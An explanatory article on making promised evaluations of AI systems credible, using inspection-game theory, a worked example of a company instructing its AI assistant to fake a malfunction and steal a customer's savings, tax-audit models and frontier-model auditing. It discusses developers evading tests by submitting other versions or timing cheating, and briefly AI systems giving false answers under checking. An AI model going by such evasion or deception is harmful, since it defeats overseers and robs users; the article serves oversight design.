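# Credible commitment to evaluate AI systems: how promised tests and inspections are made believable

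## What an evaluator and a developer promise each other

A credible commitment to evaluate an AI system is a promise of a test or inspection that others believe because whoever made it will want to keep it, or will have no choice, when the time comes. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

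Whether to believe a pledge like this depends largely on what its maker could gain by dropping it later. Economists have studied this question for about seventy years, mostly in wage talks, price wars and military deterrence, and their tools apply to AI testing with little change.

The two main parties are the developer, which is the company that builds the AI system, and the evaluator, which tests the system or inspects the company. The evaluator may be a customer, a government institute or an independent organisation. Each party can make a promise to the other, but they face different temptations to break their promises.

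The evaluator promises to test the system. Testing takes money and skilled people's time, and an evaluator that already expects the developer to behave well will be inclined to save both. The promise is aimed mainly at the developer, which should build a better system if it expects a real test.

The developer promises to submit to testing. It may be tempted to break this promise because a bad result can delay a launch or give a regulator a reason to step in, and even a test that goes well requires letting outsiders near trade secrets. The promise is meant for customers and governments, who have to decide whether to rely on a system they cannot examine themselves. Neither promise is worth much without the other, because an evaluator can do little without access, and access is no safeguard unless an evaluator uses it.

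### Four parts that can fail

A promised evaluation, in either direction, has four parts. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

- The test takes place. An evaluator short of staff may put it off until after the launch, or a developer in a hurry may never send the login details.
- The test covers the real system. A developer can hand over an older version, or one with extra safeguards, or it can change the product afterwards. Even without bad faith, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*.
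- The evaluator does the work properly. That takes enough time and access, and the freedom to choose its own measures instead of checking the ones the developer prefers.
- Somebody acts on the result. A customer walks away, say, or the developer holds back the release. A report that changes no decision protects nobody.

Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. If a customer pays a tester in advance, the test is more likely to happen, but the payment doesn't show that the tested model is the one on sale.

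The parts also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that parties often have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe, even when they care about something else. For example, a firm pays a salesman a commission on sales because it cannot measure his effort. Similarly, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, but the quality of the auditor's work is much harder to check.

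### Promises, threats and credibility

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In game theory, a threat is a pledge to penalize someone who acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to reward someone who acts in line with them (Slantchev 2014). A buyer who tells a developer "I will test your system before I buy it" is making both a promise to buy the system if it is sound and a threat not to buy it if it is bad.

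The basic tool for predicting what the parties will do is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If a forecast is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one party who believed it would have a reason to act differently from what it predicts. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives this as the main justification for the concept.

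A game can have several equilibria, though, and some rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose a ministry runs its payroll on a developer's model and threatens to drop the model if the developer refuses an inspection. If the developer believes the threat, it submits, and the ministry never has to act. Neither side gains by changing its plan, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But if the developer refused, the ministry would look at the cost of replacing its payroll software and keep the model. A developer who thought ahead to that decision would not believe the threat.

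Reinhard Selten, a German economist, ruled such cases out by requiring each player's plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Selten called this subgame perfection, and Econlib dates the idea to 1965. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared, explained that a threat or promise often carries no weight, since the player who made it would lose by acting on it later. The ministry's threat fails Selten's requirement at the moment of refusal.

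Promises have the same problem. If a promise is valuable only because it influences the other side, there is no general reason to keep it once the other side has acted. Myerson calls this a general credibility problem, and it applies to testing. An evaluator announces a test so that the developer will build a safe system, but by the time the test is due, the developer has already built the system, safe or not.

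Schelling argued that a party can make a promise or threat believable by publicly and irreversibly changing its own incentives. His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher would not convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so a seller who knows about the bet can see that he won't pay more.

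Schelling saw that the seller can undermine this arrangement by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Such a contract may therefore only shift the bargaining to the third person, and it binds best when that person is hard to reach or has a reputation to protect.

Vague terms also weaken a commitment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling reports that the agency's policy "suffered from implausibility". A developer's pledge to take "appropriate action" if a test goes badly is hard to check for much the same reason.

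Courts help a good deal by enforcing contracts, but Myerson objects that this answer is incomplete because it doesn't explain what commits the officials to do their part. In AI testing, the same question arises at each level. If an inspector is there to keep the developer honest, something has to keep the inspector doing the job.

### Alice and Bobble

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instead instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and steal both the savings and the profit.

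The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are these:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice declines | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

The player opposite Alice is the company. The assistant simply follows its instructions, and the strategic choice lies with whoever wrote them.

If Alice trusts Bobble and has no way to test the assistant, Bobble can gain 25 by cooperating or 150 by defecting, so it defects. Alice can work this out in advance. She would lose 100 by trusting Bobble and nothing by declining, so she declines and both end up with 0.

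Could she take a chance on Bobble now and then? Let *q* be the probability that Bobble defects. Trusting then gives Alice, on average,

25 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 25 − 125*q*,

which is above zero only if *q* is below one fifth. She would happily hire a company that she thought honest more than four times in five. The trouble is that if there is any chance at all of her trusting, Bobble does best by defecting every time, and at *q* = 1 she should stay away. No equilibrium exists in which she trusts even occasionally.

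The game has many Nash equilibria, and Alice walks out in all of them. Since she doesn't hire Bobble, the company can plan to defect with any probability of at least one fifth and lose nothing. Selten's requirement leaves only the equilibrium in which Bobble would certainly defect.

Bobble loses too. The two payoffs add up to 50 whether or not Bobble is honest, but Alice foresees the defection, so the 50 is never created and Bobble misses the 25 it could have earned honestly. It would be better off if it could not cheat. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This is a privilege because a company nobody can sue has trouble making a promise that anyone will accept.

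In a version of the example with a test, Bobble shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and learn what it is going to do. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the test never errs, that the assistant cannot react to being tested, and that Alice responds sensibly to what she learns. Real evaluations have none of these guarantees, but assuming them isolates the question of whether Alice will actually pay the $7,000.

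### Commitment power

Whether people keep their word usually depends on how much they would gain by breaking it. A party's commitment power is the largest gain that others can rely on it to give up to keep its word.

Suppose a plumber has agreed to come on Monday. He dislikes letting people down and wants to keep the customer, so he would turn down another job that pays $50 more, but not one that pays $500 more. His commitment power is somewhere between $50 and $500. The customer can believe him in an ordinary week, but should have a second plumber in mind after a hard frost, when burst pipes may bring him better-paid work. He could raise his commitment power, for instance by leaving a $600 deposit that he loses if he doesn't turn up, but this might take some effort to arrange and would hardly be worthwhile for a leaking tap.

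In the example without a test, Bobble gains 150 − 25 = 125 by betraying a customer who trusts it. Its promise to cooperate is credible only if its commitment power is at least 125. If its commitment power is 40, Alice has no reason to rely on the promise, even if Bobble's managers sincerely mean it today.

Alice's promise to test is far easier to make credible. If she expects Bobble to cooperate, she gains 7 by skipping the test, so a commitment power of 7 is enough, about an eighteenth of what Bobble would need. Testing still requires someone to keep a promise, but it replaces a very demanding promise by Bobble with a fairly easy one by Alice.

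It is uncertain how far the ratio applies to real AI companies. The figure of 7 is for a perfect test, and none is available. A real evaluator may also need the developer's cooperation throughout, in which case the evaluation would again depend on the developer's own promise and on what the developer would gain by withdrawing it.

### Who tests frontier models today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, those within about a year of the state of the art. Their developers test them first, but outsiders have good reason to be wary of a company's tests of its own models. Some customers, like Alice, run trials before they buy. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models on the public's behalf. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in looking for dangerous abilities or behaviour. There is also a new profession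 of auditors who would examine the whole company as well as its models.

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most of this outside work relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. Its great advantage is that the evaluator needs no special promise from the developer. But public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Testing a product already on sale also comes too late to stop its release.

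Deeper access usually depends on a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. Standards for these arrangements are still at an early stage, and developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the evaluator may publish. This influence can affect whether a test happens in time to matter, whether the evaluator can do it properly, and whether the people who would act on the result get to see it.

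Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Some of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations with an interest in more outside testing, so readers might discount their enthusiasm for it a little. But they are also among the people most likely to know what the contracts allow, and by their account an evaluator today still has to take much of what the developer says on trust.

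## Why a bare promise to inspect is not believed

Suppose Alice tells Bobble that she will test its assistant before she hands over her savings, and Bobble believes her. Bobble then has no reason to program the assistant to steal, since the test would expose the theft and Alice would leave. But if Bobble is sure to be honest, the test will find nothing, and Alice can save $7,000 by skipping it. Bobble can work this out too, so it expects her to skip the test, and without a test it does best by stealing.

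But if Alice expects a theft, she has a good reason to test after all, and then Bobble has a good reason to be honest. Economists call this an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for a check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to accounting, insurance and pollution.

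### Solving the example with a test

The test gives Alice a third option. If she tests, she hires Bobble when the assistant turns out to be honest and declines when it doesn't. The payoffs, again in thousands of dollars, are now these:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without testing | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice tests first | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |
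| Alice declines | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

If the two sides do business at all, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises and neither could gain by changing its odds. Each side's equilibrium odds are those that leave the other side indifferent between its actions, because a side that strictly preferred one action would take it every time.

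Let *q* again be the probability that Bobble defects. Trusting without a test gives Alice 25 − 125*q* on average. Testing gives her

25 × (1 − *q*) − 7 = 18 − 25*q*.

A test prevents a loss of 100 if Bobble has defected, so its expected benefit is 100*q*. This equals the test's cost when 100*q* = 7, so Bobble defects with probability 7%. For a test that costs *c*, the probability is *c*/100.

Let *t* be the probability that Alice tests. Bobble earns 25 if it cooperates, whether or not she tests. If it defects, it earns 150 when she skips the test and nothing when she tests, which averages 150 × (1 − *t*). Cooperating and defecting earn the same on average when *t* is 5/6.

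Kovařík and colleagues calculate that at these odds Alice earns 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 on average and Bobble earns 25. Both earn 0 when no test exists. A theft succeeds only if Bobble defects and Alice skips the test, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

This makes sense even if no company decides at random whether to cheat. For example, seven of a hundred companies in Bobble's position might cheat, and a customer might not know which seven.

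If Alice promises to test every time, Bobble partly believes her and expects her to test five times in six. But she is indifferent between testing and not testing, so she loses nothing by testing slightly less often. If she tested only four times in five, Bobble would earn 30 on average by defecting every time, compared with 25 by being honest.

It also remains possible that Alice walks away. If she thinks Bobble will defect with a probability of at least 72%, she sees at most a 28% chance of finding an honest assistant. An honest assistant would earn her 25, so her expected gain from testing, before paying for the test, is at most 7, which is the test's price. She therefore leaves without testing, and Bobble gains nothing by becoming honest. A market could get stuck like this despite a cheap and perfect test if customers already believed the product was a fraud.

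A more expensive test makes Alice worse off. If the test costs *c*, she earns an average of 25 − 1.25*c* in the cooperative equilibrium, which falls to zero when *c* is 20. Above 20, she would rather decline, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which she walks away.

| Cost of a test | Bobble defects | Alice tests | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
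| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| 25 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

### Cheaper tests and heavier fines

In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice doesn't test more often when tests get cheaper. Her testing rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays her programmer. If the price fell to 1 and she tested every time, Bobble would stop cheating altogether and she would be wasting her money. Instead, she tests at the same rate as before, and Bobble cheats 1% of the time rather than 7%.

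Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the cost of the test changes, the tester's probability of choosing each action stays constant and the other side's changes linearly, except at a finite number of thresholds where the equilibrium can jump.

Bobble earns 25 at any test price below 20. In this model, once tests are cheap enough for customers to come, the developer gains nothing from making them cheaper, because the whole benefit goes to the customer. Customers or governments may therefore have reason to pay for better testing tools if developers are slow to do so.

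Fines produce a stranger result. Suppose that a court fines Bobble 100 whenever a test catches it, and that the money goes to the treasury. Defecting now earns Bobble

150 × (1 − *t*) − 100 × *t* = 150 − 250*t*,

which equals 25 when *t* is 1/2. Alice's own payoffs haven't changed, so the defection rate that leaves her indifferent is still 7%. The fine cuts her testing from 5/6 to 1/2 and has no effect on how often Bobble tries to steal.

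Average earnings don't change either. But with less testing, more of the attempts succeed, so 3.5% of dealings now end in a theft, three times as many as before. Alice makes up her losses by spending less on tests. If the thefts also hurt people outside the deal, the fine leaves them worse off, because they save nothing on tests.

Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. It depends on both players being quite sophisticated strategists. Bobble has to foresee that Alice will inspect less often when the fine goes up, and she has to cut back by the right amount.

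### What people do in experiments

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment on the paradox with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, the computer matched two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, with two inspectors, who each watched one of them.

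A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups began with the light punishment and others with the heavy one.

In this game, the equilibrium theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, which is 50% whatever the punishment. The inspection rate is the thief's gain divided by the punishment, so it should fall from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

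| | Predicted | Observed, light punishment first | Observed, heavy punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the punishment rose, but the drop was far smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. Many people could have earned more by choosing differently. Under the heavy punishment, with inspectors looking about 35% of the time, a theft lost the thief nearly 4 points on average, but a third or more of the potential thieves still stole.

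Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce the pattern with simulated players. Players who learned from experience and calculated without error matched the theory on average, but their rates of theft and inspection fluctuated widely. Players whose decisions were about half calculation and half random noise matched the human data most closely. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Rauhut (2009) analyzed the data separately in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* and found that people learn only slowly in such situations.

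It is unclear how far this carries over to AI companies. A developer with lawyers and a government institute with a planning department might behave more as the theory predicts than participants with 30 rounds of practice did. If so, heavier fines would help less than they did in Leipzig.

A larger and more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. A second, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. The fine for a detected taker ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Either the enforcer, the third member or a computer set the fine, depending on the group.

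When a person had chosen the fine, enforcers picked higher chances of detection when the fine was higher. This is the opposite of the paradox, although only 27 of these 151 groups had a fine of 1,300 or more. When the computer drew the fine at random, its size did not affect enforcers' choices. Enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so a purely selfish one would always have chosen a 25% chance of detection. Those who paid for more presumably cared about the charity or wanted takers punished.

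The potential takers were shown the fine but not the chance of detection, and they earned money for guessing that chance correctly. About a third expected more detection with higher fines, about a third expected less, and the average guess hardly changed. Higher fines still reduced taking, because being caught cost more. But a legislature that raises the maximum fine for unsafe AI shouldn't expect developers to think inspections are more likely.

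### Audits without commitment

Tax authorities have Alice's problem on a much larger scale. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) explains why taxpayers might not believe an announced audit policy. Once the returns are in, the policy that was best for keeping people honest is typically no longer the best one for the agency to follow. Taxpayers foresee this, so the announcement is an "empty threat".

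In their own model, therefore, the taxpayer reports first and the agency then decides whether to audit. They assume that the agency maximises revenue minus audit costs and that an audit always uncovers the true income. Some of the model's taxpayers are honest out of habit, and the rest cheat when it pays.

Some made-up numbers show how such a model works. Suppose that half of all taxpayers have a high income, and that a high earner who reports a low income saves $10,000 in tax. Anyone caught owes the tax plus a $10,000 fine. An audit costs $4,000. In equilibrium, a quarter of high earners cheat and the agency audits half of the low reports. One low report in five is then false, so the average audit brings in a fifth of $20,000, or $4,000, which just covers its cost.

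If the fine rises to $30,000, the agency audits only a quarter of the low reports, much as Alice relaxed. But cheating also falls, from a quarter of high earners to a ninth. Unlike Alice, the agency keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes each successful audit worth more to it. The paradox of penalties therefore depends on who receives the fine.

A tight budget can prevent audits from deterring cheating. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) concludes that an agency that cannot afford the audits it would like to make generally faces total noncompliance. In the earlier example with the $10,000 fine, the agency might have the budget to audit only one taxpayer in five. Even if everyone were honest, half of the returns would report a low income, and the agency could check only 40% of them, less than the 50% needed to deter cheating. Every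 high earner therefore cheats, which adds more low reports and reduces the share the agency can check. A small government institute responsible for evaluating dozens of new AI models may be in a similar position.

A tax agency can also use the returns it receives to decide where to look. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) models taxpayers who know their own income and an agency that knows only how incomes are distributed. After reading each return, the agency chooses how much effort to put into checking it, and more effort makes it more likely to learn the truth. In equilibrium, it checks the lowest reported incomes hardest, because those are the reports a cheat would most like it to accept. If developers' safety reports work in a similar way, evaluators that cannot commit in advance would look hardest at the developers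 that claim the least risk.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a party that can write a contract but cannot commit to carrying out an audit, such as a buyer whose supplier alone knows the cost of production. The supplier is tempted to exaggerate the cost, so the contract has to give the supplier a reason to be truthful and the buyer a reason to check. Khalil finds that the best contract asks a high-cost supplier to produce more than it would if the buyer knew the true cost.

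Khalil also finds that audits are more likely without commitment than with it. An outsider who saw many inspections might therefore conclude that the promise to inspect was working, even though some cheating continued. In the cooperative equilibrium of the running example, Alice also tests most of the time, but she can't commit to a testing rate before Bobble decides. Game theorists call such a commitment inspector leadership.

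If the inspector is bound by a promise to audit, the standard advice is to make penalties as large as possible and audits as accurate as possible. Pollrich (2015), in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, shows that neither rule holds without a binding promise. Moderate penalties and imperfect audits can then be better because they help give the inspector a reason to carry out the audit.

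The same equilibrium appears in AI training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the checking rate is the first system's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its penalty for a bad one, so a heavier penalty means less checking. The researchers respond by adjusting both systems' rewards during training. In tests on programming problems with a small open model, this cut false answers by up to 52%. But nobody can set the rewards of both an AI company and its evaluator in this way.

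### Inspectors with other reasons to look

The argument that a bare promise to inspect won't be believed assumes that Alice cares only about avoiding a theft and that an honest Bobble leaves her nothing to find. Some real inspectors have other reasons to do their work.

An inspector may gain personally by catching someone. If Alice rather than the treasury receives the fine of 100, a test that catches Bobble is worth 200 to her instead of 100, and the equilibrium defection rate halves to 3.5%. A larger reward would lower the rate further, but never to zero, because an inspector who gains only from catches stops inspecting when there is no one to catch. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) tested this in an experiment with 200 people. Higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which it does not predict.

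Rewarding the developer for good behaviour can backfire in theory. If Alice paid Bobble a bonus of 5 for each clean test, testing an honest company would cost her 12 instead of 7, and defection would rise from 7% to about 11%. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) likewise predicts that in inspection games, fines deter violations while bonuses for compliance encourage violations. In its experiment, fines were effective.

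A promise to inspect is much more believable when the inspector values the information itself. Suppose each test also teaches Alice something worth 10 to her, such as how to get better returns from an honest assistant or how a crooked one works. The test then costs her 7 and brings in at least 10, so she runs it every time, whatever she expects of Bobble. Knowing this, Bobble always cooperates. The equilibrium in which she walks away also disappears, because she would now rather test than leave. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a test with a negative net cost is always worth running.

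A research institute that wants to know what new models can do, and would publish a clean result as readily as a bad one, may be close to this position. But its researchers might not be interested in the tests that protect the public. They could learn a lot from testing an early version of a model and then have little interest in testing the version on sale.

An evaluator's curiosity can also put the developer off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two potential partners in a start-up, one of whom would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other partner could easily simulate the first one's choices, he would learn the password and take the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to join, so both would be better off if simulation were difficult. A developer with valuable trade secrets may be similarly wary of an evaluator who is keen to see everything.

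Finally, an inspector may not know what kind of company it is dealing with. Suppose one company in ten would steal whatever the consequences, and the others would steal only when they expect to gain from it. A test prevents a loss of 100 one time in ten, so it is worth 10 on average even if all the other companies behave. The inspector therefore has a reason to test every time, and the other companies stay honest because they believe it will.

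Adding companies that are honest on principle doesn't reduce the overall rate of defection until they make up more than 93% of the total. Testing becomes worthwhile only when the overall rate reaches 7%, so the more honest companies there are, the more often each of the others can defect before that happens. If 80% of companies would never steal, for example, the remaining 20% can each defect 35% of the time before the overall rate reaches 7%.

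This kind of uncertainty is probably the best reason to expect AI evaluators to keep some of their promises without outside pressure. An honest developer can unknowingly build a model with a dangerous ability or a fault, so an evaluator may still find something important by inspecting it. But the incentive to inspect lasts only while the evaluator has enough doubt about the result. With stakes like Alice's, an evaluator who had seen enough clean results to put the chance of a serious problem below 7% would again save money by not inspecting.

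## Committing in advance to a rate of inspection

Alice's promise to test fails because she can still change her mind after Bobble has built the assistant. She would do better if she could tell Bobble her odds of testing beforehand and then be unable to change them. This arrangement is called inspector leadership. The inspector announces its inspection probabilities first and has to stick to them, and the other side decides how to behave knowing those odds.

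The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced the idea in 1966, building on a model of arms control inspections. As von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector is the natural party to announce its strategy first. It can openly say that it will visit 80% of the time and use a roulette wheel to choose the occasions, whereas a company with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will break the rules 7% of the time.

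### The running example with a binding promise

If Alice has to test every time, a dishonest assistant can never earn Bobble anything, so Bobble cooperates. Alice makes 25 from the assistant and pays 7 for the test, which leaves her with 18, compared with 16.25 without a binding promise.

Alice can do better still by testing a little less often, since Bobble cooperates whenever *t*, the probability of a test, is above 5/6. At a rate just over 5/6, she spends about 5.83 on tests on average and earns about 19.17.

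This is almost the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium. At exactly 5/6, Bobble is indifferent between honesty and theft, and at a slightly higher rate Bobble prefers honesty. In the mixed equilibrium, Bobble has to steal sometimes or Alice would have no reason to test, but once she has no choice about testing, no thefts are needed. The same thing happens in von Stengel's more general model. The inspector commits to the probabilities it would have used anyway and the inspected party earns what it did before, but the inspector does better because the inspected party stops cheating.

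The binding promise also eliminates the equilibrium in which Alice walks away. Even if Bobble expected her to leave whenever the wheel landed on "no test", an honest assistant would still earn 25 each time she tested, while a dishonest one would earn nothing.

When Alice's promise to test at a set rate is binding, fines help her, as most people would expect. With a fine of 100 for a theft that a test uncovers, Bobble cooperates at any testing rate above 1/2, and Alice's earnings rise to about 21.5. Without a binding promise, she responded to the same fine by testing less and ended up no better off.

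| | Alice tests | Bobble defects | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding promise, no fine | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| No binding promise, fine of 100 | 1/2 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| Bound to test every time | always | never | 18 | 25 |
| Bound to a rate just over 5/6 | just over 5/6 | never | 19.17 | 25 |
| Bound to a rate just over 1/2, fine of 100 | just over 1/2 | never | 21.5 | 25 |

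For a fine of *F*, the rate has to be above 125/(150 + *F*). A fine of 1,100 would lower this threshold to one test in ten and raise Alice's earnings to about 24.3, as long as Bobble could pay the fine.

Commitment also makes more expensive tests worthwhile. Without it, Alice gave up on Bobble once a test cost more than 20. If she can commit to a testing rate just over 5/6, and there is no fine, she still makes a profit as long as a test costs less than 30.

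The right rate depends on how tempted the developer is. A company that could steal only 50 would stay honest if Alice tested just over half the time. An evaluator that announces one rate for everyone therefore has to set it for the most tempted company, and tests the others more than necessary. It could announce a separate rate for each company instead, but these are harder to work out when several companies respond at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies an auditor who commits to audit probabilities for many parties, and notes that finding the best commitment is known to be computationally hard even with two parties.

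### A small promise in place of a large one

Under inspector leadership, someone must still keep a promise, but Alice needs a commitment power of only 7 to carry out each test, while Bobble would need 125 for a bare promise of honesty.

She could also threaten to sue Bobble after a theft. Suppose a lawsuit would ruin Bobble but cost her 60 in fees and recover none of her savings. Once the theft had happened, suing would only add to her losses, so the threat would need a commitment power of 60. The promise to test is by far the easiest of the three promises to keep.

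It is therefore better to judge an evaluation by how much it reduces the commitment power that the parties need, because it doesn't guarantee good behaviour on its own. This reduction can grow with the stakes. If Alice had ten times as much money to invest, Bobble would gain 1,250 by betraying her, but the programmer might charge about the same to examine the assistant. More powerful AI systems probably cost more to test, though, and the advantage would shrink if testing costs rose as fast as the developer's temptation.

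### One inspection for several releases

An evaluator may have enough staff for only one thorough inspection in a year when a developer puts out four releases. If the evaluator announces which release it will inspect, the developer has to behave well only for that one.

Von Stengel's model covers this case. There are *n* releases to come and *m* inspections left, and the developer can see each inspection as it happens. If an inspection coincides with a violation, the inspector always detects it and the game ends. The penalty factor *b* is the developer's loss when caught, as a multiple of what it would have gained by getting away with it. The inspector should examine the next release with probability

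*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *m*, of the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, multiplied by *b* to the power *m* − *i*.

With a single inspection, this simplifies to *p* = 1/(*n* + *b*). For four releases and a penalty factor of 1, the odds are these:

| Release | Chance of inspection if it is still unused | Overall chance |
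|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Fourth | certain | 2/5 |

Suppose the developer wants to cheat once, for a gain of 1. If it cheats on the first release, it gains 1 four times in five and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 3/5. If it waits until the inspection is over and then cheats, it gains 1 whenever the inspection falls on one of the first three releases, which also averages 3/5, so the developer gains nothing by timing its cheating.

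The last release gets double weight because an inspection held in reserve deters cheating on every release up to the end. With a heavier penalty, the inspector can wait longer, since a smaller chance of being caught is enough to deter early cheating. The odds don't depend on how many violations the developer has already got away with, which is useful because the inspector usually doesn't know that number.

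While the inspection is unused, the developer complies if the evaluator can commit to these odds and sometimes cheats if it cannot. If the evaluator loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, commitment cuts its expected loss from about 0.86 to 0.6.

The remaining 0.6 comes from the period after the inspection, when the developer knows there won't be another. A developer that wanted to cheat as often as possible would get an average of 1.2 unguarded releases out of the four.

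Von Stengel mentions one remedy as a possible extension. A treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections, rather than their number, and use a public randomising device. With a separate draw for each release, the developer never knows whether it has had its last inspection. It has no incentive to cheat if the chance of inspection is above 1/(1 + *b*), which is one half when the penalty factor *b* is 1 and one quarter when it is 3.

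If the evaluator inspects each release with a probability just over one quarter, it still averages only about one inspection per four releases, but no release is safe to cheat on. It would need some spare capacity, though, because the number of inspections varies. When four releases each have an independent one-in-four chance of inspection, there is about a 32% chance that none is inspected and about a 5% chance that three or more are.

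### Making the rate binding

The easiest way for Alice to bind herself is to pay early. She can give the programmer the $7,000 before Bobble builds the assistant and send Bobble the receipt. Skipping the test then saves her nothing, as long as the payment is non-refundable. If the programmer would return $5,000 to be let off the work, she would have a reason to cancel. The receipt also doesn't show that the programmer tested the assistant carefully, or at all, and proving that is a separate problem. Because Alice pays for a test every time, she earns 18 rather than 19.17.

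A government institute can do something similar with a budget that it may spend only on tests. If it has to return whatever is left at the end of the year, it saves nothing by cancelling a test. But it may still be short of skilled staff, and its managers can still move their best people to more interesting work.

Reimbursing the inspector for each test works reliably only if the payer knows exactly what an inspection costs, including the effort, as Achim and Knoepfle (2024) point out in *Relational enforcement*. In the running example, a refund of 5 would leave Alice with a cost of 2, so without a binding promise Bobble would still defect 2% of the time. A refund of 8 would give her a profit on each test, so she would test every time and Bobble would be honest, but the sponsor would pay for more tests than it needed.

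Achim and Knoepfle prefer that different people schedule inspections and carry them out. In German bank supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, performs them. The body that schedules an audit doesn't bear its cost, so it isn't tempted to skip it. For AI, a ministry could choose which models to test and a technical institute could test them.

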